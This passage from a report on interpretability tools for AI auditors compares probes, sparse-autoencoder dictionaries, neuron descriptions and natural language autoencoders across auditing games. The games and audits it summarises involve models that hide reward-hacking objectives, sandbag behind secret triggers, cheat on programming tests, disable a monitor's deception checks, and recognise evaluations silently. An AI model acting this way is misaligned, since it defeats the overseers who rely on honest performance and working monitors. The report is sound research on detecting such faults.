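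$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $p$ is the estimated probability of harmful intent. Training finds the direction $w$ and the constant $b$, which total 2,049 numbers for the Qwen model in the earlier examples, compared with about 537 million for one layer of its dictionary.

A dictionary makes it possible to build a probe that uses only the strengths of a few features. Researchers had good reason to expect such a probe to work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can learn to rely on coincidences in its training examples, such as a phrase that happens to appear in most of the harmful ones. Restricting the probe to a few meaningful features should leave fewer coincidences for it to learn.

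Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in prompts that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and then tested the probes on new jailbreaks. The ordinary probes did better, and did so well that the team expected labs could already use them for cheap monitoring of their most capable models.

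The team wasn't sure why the dictionaries did worse. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the ordinary probe combines many weaker clues. Or perhaps the model has the concept and the dictionary missed it. The toy dictionary from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose the third number in the activation is 0.2 when the user means harm and −0.2 otherwise. The dictionary describes both (3, 4, 0.2) and (3, 4, −0.2) as the fourth feature at strength 5, so no probe on its features can tell them apart, though an ordinary probe can learn to read the third number.

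The dictionary probes did help in one way, by letting the team quickly spot and remove accidental patterns in its dataset. Removing them made the comparison slightly unfair to the dictionaries, because the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned those patterns. The team thought it could probably have found the patterns without a dictionary, given more time.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline, and ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods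 that used the raw activations.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on a task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and scores it on separate test data. If dictionary probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

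The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they expected to favour dictionaries. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5 per cent, and gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. Dictionary probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks the researchers also changed the test prompts, for instance by switching the language or using cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Ordinary probes often performed better after these changes.

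One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one, the score on the changed prompts rose by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second task improved by 0.052. Readable labels can help repair a probe, though these gains are small.

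Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. But Rajamanoharan had also helped develop JumpReLU and Gemma Scope, and so had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

### DeepMind's change of direction

After these probe results, DeepMind's team cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Other groups' findings also influenced the decision: dictionaries had done worse than simpler methods at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge, and the few successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. In a comment on the post, a member of the team wrote that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

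In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader shift by the team, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving safety problems directly, with experiments to measure its progress. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 that month.

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the probing experiments tested the wrong thing, namely whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that cope better with new prompts, and that a fairer test would let people decide which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. The DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a clear gap suggested the dictionaries had failed to find the right concepts.

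Marks also described a case where an auditor may be unable to use a probe. A model might tell users the answer it represents as right, or the answer it represents the users as thinking is right. To train a probe that separates these, an auditor needs examples where the two answers differ and someone knows which one the model gave. Such examples may be very hard to collect, and someone with labelled features might be able to separate the two mechanisms without them. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. This suggests trying a probe first and turning to features when an auditor can't find the examples.

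### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Researchers built feature dictionaries because single neurons looked unreadable. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and was previously at OpenAI, helped produce some of that evidence.

Much of the evidence that neurons are hard to interpret came from image models. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata blames weak tools and the model's design. After later improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

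Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, not the mix of unrelated concepts we would expect if superposition were the explanation. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

Language models need a little more explanation. In many recent ones, including Qwen's, a neuron multiplies two readings of the activation $x$ that enters the MLP:

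$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The lists $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's own weights. The SiLU function stays close to zero for negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged. The first reading therefore acts as a gate, and the second mostly determines whether the result is positive or negative. A neuron can do different things when it is positive and when it is negative, so Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

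In early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Many neurons that seem to do several things may have extended an earlier job. One first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

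*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 2.9 per cent. A description of a neuron may therefore need to cover only its rare, strong activations. The team also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have one role that matters far more than any other.

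AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the test could undo.

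The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text will rarely share even the neuron's general subject. The 2.9 per cent is an average, so losses on unusual text could be larger. Auditors also care more about rare roles than most researchers do, since a fault could occur in a role like the rare "Tornado" one that Tigges and colleagues describe for a Colorado neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

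The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The work is disputed, as the headline suggests. It contradicts the superposition hypothesis, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) had restated in August, before Goodfire published.

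But Turner and colleagues also point out that even perfect dictionary features have overlapping directions, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Features that never interact on real text can therefore have large dot products, which an auditor could mistake for real mechanisms.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The neuron Bricken and colleagues found is hard to describe as having one job under any definition, though it came from a very small model. It seems too early for auditors to give up on dictionaries because of the neuron results.

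If Goodfire is right, an auditor with a model's weights already has the neurons to study and needs only descriptions of them. An auditor of a closed model would have to ask for neuron activations specifically. Most published dictionaries are trained on residual stream activations, and an auditor can't compute neuron activations from those without the model's weights.

### Descriptions in sentences

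The most developed alternative is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is text instead of a list of features.

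An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under inspection. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer under study. It reads only the description and produces an activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

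$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is a description that it writes, and $R$ is the reconstructor. Training has two stages:

1. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many snippets of text, with an emphasis on what a model reading them would be processing. They train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
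2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately. The reconstructor keeps training on these descriptions at the same time.

After the first stage, the reconstructions typically account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations. By the end, they account for 60 to 80 per cent.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and in principle the two parts could develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

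The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for these two kinds of claims and checking important conclusions by other means.

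### What the descriptions added to Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The Qwen team fixed a similar fault by suppressing a feature, but this didn't reveal what had caused the fault.

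In another test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built from dictionary features. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool, which helped confirm the explanation.

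The researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested in its written output. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, they flagged only 2, both about designing evaluations.

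The researchers couldn't observe directly whether Claude recognised a test, so they checked whether the measured rate of recognition moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing the situation as a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that Claude recognised a fifth of the tests.

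Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared NLAs with dictionaries in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

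Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help agents find it, with or without that data. They surfaced features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

The comparison favoured NLAs in one respect. The researchers trained both tools on general text that didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had learned from them. Auditors could give an NLA the same advantage on a real model, but only if they had its weights. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the connecting idea, while those trained two-thirds of the way through revealed only particular biases. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

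### Why a lab can't safely publish an NLA for a closed model

Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models. It couldn't do the same for Claude without giving away much of Claude itself. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model with some extra training, so it probably keeps many of the original's abilities. The reconstructor contains a lightly altered version of every layer up to the one under study. Releasing either would disclose much more than releasing a dictionary that reveals the model's hidden size.

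An auditor of a closed model would therefore have to ask the lab to run the NLA. This fits well with supervised access, because the lab can return text without sending activations. The auditor should ask for the accuracy of each reconstruction and for descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since repetition across those descriptions is one of the better signs that a claim is true.

The computation required limits how much an auditor can request. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Training also takes substantial computation, with the main stage for Gemma 3 27B running for a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A well-funded auditor could afford to do this for an open-weight model.

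### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Understanding models fully had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better.

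Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, auditors who read only text will miss more. AI systems have also aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models during the attacks. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that read activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

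The team also keeps producing new tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at that layer. They published the code, a set of trained lenses, and a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model.

Anthropic still used a dictionary to inspect Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. But demanding only dictionaries is risky, because a lab that stopped training them for new models would have nothing to hand over, or could satisfy the demand with a dictionary for a model that few people still use.

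### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of dictionaries have a good answer to the probe results. An auditor can train a probe only for a problem that somebody has already imagined. A dictionary contains thousands of features that nobody had to specify in advance, and one of them may fire where it shouldn't. DeepMind's team largely agreed. It no longer hoped that dictionaries would break a model down completely and cleanly, but still thought they showed promise for discovering unexpected problems.

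People in the discussion with Marks disagreed about how much this is worth. Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to problems nobody anticipated. Another participant thought dictionaries could suggest hypotheses, but wasn't sure they did so better than methods that need only a model's outputs and no expensive training.

NLAs are now an alternative for this job, because they also work without a question from the auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine what question would have led someone to notice the early references to Russian. An NLA can also describe an activation in any words, while a dictionary is limited to the features it has learned.

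Dictionaries still have some advantages. They need less compute, so auditors can run them on far more text than an NLA could cover. They apply simple operations to an activation, which makes them less likely to introduce false details than a language model that writes fluent paragraphs. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as its own hidden trigger, even when other tools can detect it. An auditor with both could scan a long transcript with a dictionary, then use the NLA to describe the few tokens where something odd happened.

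### What to request

| The auditor's task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known problem | Weights and labelled examples | Activations, or permission to train a probe on the lab's servers |
| Study individual neurons | Weights and neuron descriptions | Neuron activations for chosen prompts, with descriptions |
| Get explanations in sentences | A released NLA, or the computing to train one | Descriptions from an NLA that the lab runs, with reconstruction accuracy |
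| Search for unexpected problems | Weights with a dictionary, an NLA or both | Features and NLA descriptions, plus a way to test suspicions by steering |

An auditor who can make only one request of a closed lab should ask for activations, or for the right to run approved code on them. Either is enough to train a probe, and code running on the lab's servers could also apply any dictionary or NLA the lab has. The request should cover several layers, because a tool that reveals a fault at one layer can miss it at another. Including the MLP neurons as well as the residual stream would save the auditor from having to renegotiate if Goodfire turns out to be right.

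A dictionary is still worth asking for when the lab has already trained one, since it costs the lab little to run. But auditors can't use a dictionary without the model's activations, so a contract or law would need to name both.

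## Whether auditors find more with a dictionary

A dictionary is worth naming in a contract or a law only if auditors find more faults with one than without. Several groups have tested this with auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a planted fault.

The results so far give modest support to the idea that dictionaries help auditors find more. One auditor used a dictionary to solve a hard case in 90 minutes, but a simple text search found the same evidence. In the largest comparison, an AI investigator did little better with a dictionary than without one. None of these studies compared matched human teams with and without a dictionary, which would be the most direct test.

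### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known game. The researchers used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the previous section, which exploits biases in reward models. They left five of the 52 fictional biases out of the training that taught it to do this, and the model exploited those five too. This made them confident that it had learned to seek high scores in general rather than 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this when asked, so they also trained it to hide its aim.

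Four teams then investigated the model. They first explored it freely, then received one example of its odd behaviour. They had to explain the behaviour's cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams that succeeded all had a sample of the model's training data, and the team that failed had none. They found the small set of documents that described the biases, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial. But the teams also had different levels of access to the model, so the missing data may not fully explain why the fourth team failed.

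The best-performing team used a dictionary. One researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of them activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases, which led the team to the answer after 90 minutes of work.

The researchers later found the documents just as well by using the same prompt in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The auditor's success had astonished them at first, because it seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so a search engine might have matched them without looking inside the model.

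The dictionary did better on a different problem. Suppose the model puts chocolate in an omelette and an auditor wants to know why. A semantic search for the recipe finds only other recipes. Most of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about cooking, but some are about reward-model biases. The researchers turned these on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. They did this test after the game, though, when they already knew the answer.

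In the game, the training data therefore mattered more than the dictionary. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and says the work doesn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

Later tests with AI investigators gave mixed results. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent investigated the same model using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and one weakness was that it fixated on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. They report that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to finding the objective. They had also used this test while developing the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

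Dictionaries did worse in the 2026 game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on the same kind of model, possibly because of their training data. For the 2025 game, the researchers trained the dictionary on text that included the invented documents, so it could learn features for reward-model biases. The 2026 dictionary was trained only on general text.

### The open replication

Outside auditors will often be in the weaker position because their public dictionary wasn't trained on the text that caused the fault. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a dictionary can reveal. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents, then taught it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

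The replica was harder to audit with black-box methods than Anthropic's original model. Making the original write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about its biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4 per cent. On the replica, both rates were close to zero.

The researchers then used Goodfire's public dictionary for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. They added up each feature's strength on the token for the word "assistant" across many conversations and examined the top 20. One feature, number 30277, fired where the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, adding pointless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents.

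A clue like this would be very useful to an auditor, because these habits have nothing obvious in common. But in the ordinary Llama, the same feature fires mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label written for that model could easily overlook the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for and did not run a game. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

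A smaller follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used a public dictionary to compare answers in which a deceptive model hid its objective with answers in which it confessed. 43 features still differed after a strict correction for testing so many. The difference also appeared in other releases of the data, but only when the analysis covered the model's answers alone. The method needs examples of confessions, which an auditor won't have if the model never confesses.

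### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat the same test, because they know the answer after the first time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models, one for each combination.

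The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers varied its other tools to see which ones helped. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 audits per set.

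| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Dictionary features | Little benefit over chat alone |
| The same three black-box techniques, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
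| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words the investigator chose. In the batch versions, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. The tools helped because of this batching, since the same techniques did not help an investigator that had to write each input itself.

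White-box tools helped most on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but the dictionary contributed little. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

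The dictionary did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. On one version of this model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Features about AI governance and criticism of government systems prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and its questions exposed the bias. It did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 attempts with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two batch tools.

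These results probably understate what a dictionary can do. The investigator received only a fixed report on 50 general prompts, which listed the strongest features at each token after another AI model had filtered out the less meaningful ones. It couldn't run text of its choice through the dictionary to see which features fired while the model was misbehaving, or steer with those features to test a suspicion. Those two steps gave the dictionary its advantage over a text search in the omelette case. The dictionary, from Goodfire, also covered only a single layer of the ordinary Llama, not the altered models.

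### From a clue to a diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools in AuditBench that produced good evidence often failed to make the investigator more successful, which they call a "tool-to-agent gap". In one model, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. The dictionary report for this model included a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points to the right subject. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

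Anyone who already knows about the cheating can see that the feature is relevant, but an auditor who doesn't know has to pick it out of a long list and then think of the right test. The researchers had to filter the list in several stages before the investigator could use it.

Some tools also misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those. It left other tools unused, and never tried completing text one input at a time in two-thirds of the audits that offered this option.

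A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same evidence, and much stronger models now exist. Human experts might also do better, but AuditBench didn't test them. The gap suggests that giving outside auditors a dictionary will achieve little unless they also have time to learn it and freedom to run follow-up tests.

### The UK institute's game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute. A sandbagging model conceals its abilities by doing worse on tests than it could. One team prepared five models, and another team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

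Two of the five were guilty:

- Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless the prompt began with a secret string of tokens.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed normally.

The other three models were benign, but the first team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked far too weak for its size.

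The investigators had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they weren't allowed to fine-tune. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes they had trained to detect deception fired strongly on Cedar across many tests. But the probes also fired on double negatives, and the investigators did not trust them enough to change their minds.

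In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They tested models by training each on a single correct answer and measuring how much its scores rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the investigators recognised it as a sandbagger, and they also cleared Maple. But they didn't have time to try this on the hacking challenges, and they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

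Dictionaries had no part in either score, because the investigators never used one. Training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's dictionary on Cedar and Oak only after the game, when they knew that both models were sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for a general audience, describes both probes and sparse autoencoders as useful for identifying sandbagging but fragile, which is more favorable to dictionaries than the paper is.

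Some features were suggestive. The most active included ones for programming errors, hedging and refusals. A feature for the assistant "acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat, and this difference was larger in Cedar than in the unaltered Llama. But it was not among the most active features, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. In the unaltered Llama, the most active feature on the tests was one for explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remained "largely divided" over whether a dictionary would have helped.

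This game is still an argument for releasing dictionaries. The investigators had 240 person-hours and full access to the weights, but they didn't use dictionaries because none were supplied with the models. A public dictionary existed for the Llama model that Cedar and Oak were based on, but the rules forbade the investigators to work out which original models the first team had used. If each model had come with a matching dictionary, they could at least have tried using it.

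### A game won without a dictionary

Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that did not hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and one human researcher then correctly identified all five within two hours.

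They report no use of a dictionary. The AI agent flagged only one saboteur in its overall report and scores. In one conversation, that model was supposed to repair a safety monitor but disabled the monitor's checks for deception. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations, which included clear acts of sabotage and statements of intent. When a fault leaves evidence this plain, auditors may gain more from reading conversations carefully than from a dictionary. They would have more need of a dictionary with a model like Cedar, whose conversations contained nothing suspicious.

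### Audits of real models

Measuring what dictionaries contribute to real audits is harder, because nobody knows in advance which faults a model has. The most relevant published case is Anthropic's inspection of Claude Mythos Preview, where the company found an "avoiding suspicion" feature. Such a feature could help an auditor distinguish deliberate evasion from an honest mistake when the conversation leaves both possible. But a real audit has no control group, so nobody can tell whether the auditors would have missed the behaviour without a dictionary.

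In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, dictionary features helped confirm an explanation that natural language autoencoders had suggested. Natural language autoencoders also provided the clearest cases in which auditors learned something from a model's activations that its behaviour had not shown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, these tools revealed that the model had reasoned about how an answer would be graded in training without writing that reasoning down.

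OpenAI has used dictionaries to explain bad behaviour that it had already seen. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method from the company's earlier research that compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. The method first picks out the features whose activity changed most. This narrows the search a great deal, but it requires both versions of the model, and outside auditors may receive only the finished one. The rules of the UK game did not allow such a comparison.

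These examples all come from developers, who decide which cases to publish. They show that a company's own researchers find dictionaries useful for some questions, but not how often the researchers looked through the features and learned nothing.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

Planted faults are in some ways easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually create them by briefly training a model on one subject, which changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that develops over the whole of training might be spread more thinly. Anthropic's hidden-objective model was also trained on documents that plainly described its fault. With an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of its outputs contained information about the biases. One of the researchers expected that this rate would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's main training. A real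 fault may have no document explaining it, in which case auditors can't use a search engine or a feature to find one.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. The UK team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so Cedar never had to work out when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a real sandbagger might have to reason about this, which would give auditors more to detect in its text and activations.

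Planting a fault can also create others by accident. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models kept writing after the end of an answer and invented a reply from the user. This problem, caused by an error in the training data, affected 20.3 per cent of the audit transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who reported the invented replies before the correction would have received no credit, even though the fault was real.

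AuditBench's scoring also differs from real life because it allowed ten guesses and didn't penalise wrong ones. A real auditor who accused a company of ten faults and was right about one would soon lose credibility. This matters for dictionaries because some features suggest a fault in models that don't have one, as the refusal feature did in Llama. The UK game is more realistic in this respect because it included models without faults.

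### An experiment that would settle it

In a fair test, two groups of auditors would have the same models, the same hours, and the same access to weights and training data, and one group, chosen at random, would also get a dictionary. The other group should have good alternatives, including semantic search, probes and the batch tools from AuditBench, because otherwise a better result with the dictionary might show only that some tool is better than none. The group with the dictionary should be free to choose its own prompts and to steer the models. Some of the models should have no hidden problems, and false reports of problems should count against a group.

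The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. If $p_1$ is the success rate without a dictionary and $p_2$ the rate with one, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

If a dictionary raised auditors' success rate from 25 to 75 per cent, a trial comparing teams with and without one would need 12 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Anthropic's auditing game had four teams in total. If a dictionary raised success from 35 to 50 per cent, the trial would need about 167 teams in each group, far more than anyone could realistically recruit.

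Researchers could get more data from each team by having it audit several models, half of them with a dictionary and half without. They could also use AI investigators for most of the audits and human teams to check whether the pattern holds for people. The audits would still need to cover a variety of faults, not just repeated attempts on one model, because a dictionary may happen to have a good feature for one fault and none for another.

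A third group could use a dictionary trained on the original model instead of the altered one. This would show how much auditors lose when a model has had more training since its dictionary was made.

The faults should include some that nobody planted. Labs keep early versions of their models and have since traced some of those versions' faults to a cause. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian would be a good candidate, because Anthropic has a likely explanation that judges could use to score the auditors' answers. Only Anthropic has that version, so it would have to run the test, but outside auditors could take part by working on the company's servers.

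## Whether outsiders could train their own dictionaries

Auditors wouldn't need a lab to release its dictionary if they could train one themselves. They can't do this for a closed model, because they don't have its activations to train on, but they can for an open-weight model. Renting the computing power to train one dictionary for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would cost less than $10,000 at current prices. A suite with many dictionaries at each layer, like Google DeepMind's, would cost from about $80,000 to more than $600,000 for the same model.

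### Closed models

Training a dictionary takes billions of activations, which only the developer of a closed model has. Customers receive text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers only a model's final weight matrix, not the activations in earlier layers. An auditor could train an open imitation on a closed model's answers, but the imitation would be a different network with its own feature directions, so a dictionary trained on it would describe the imitation rather than the closed model.

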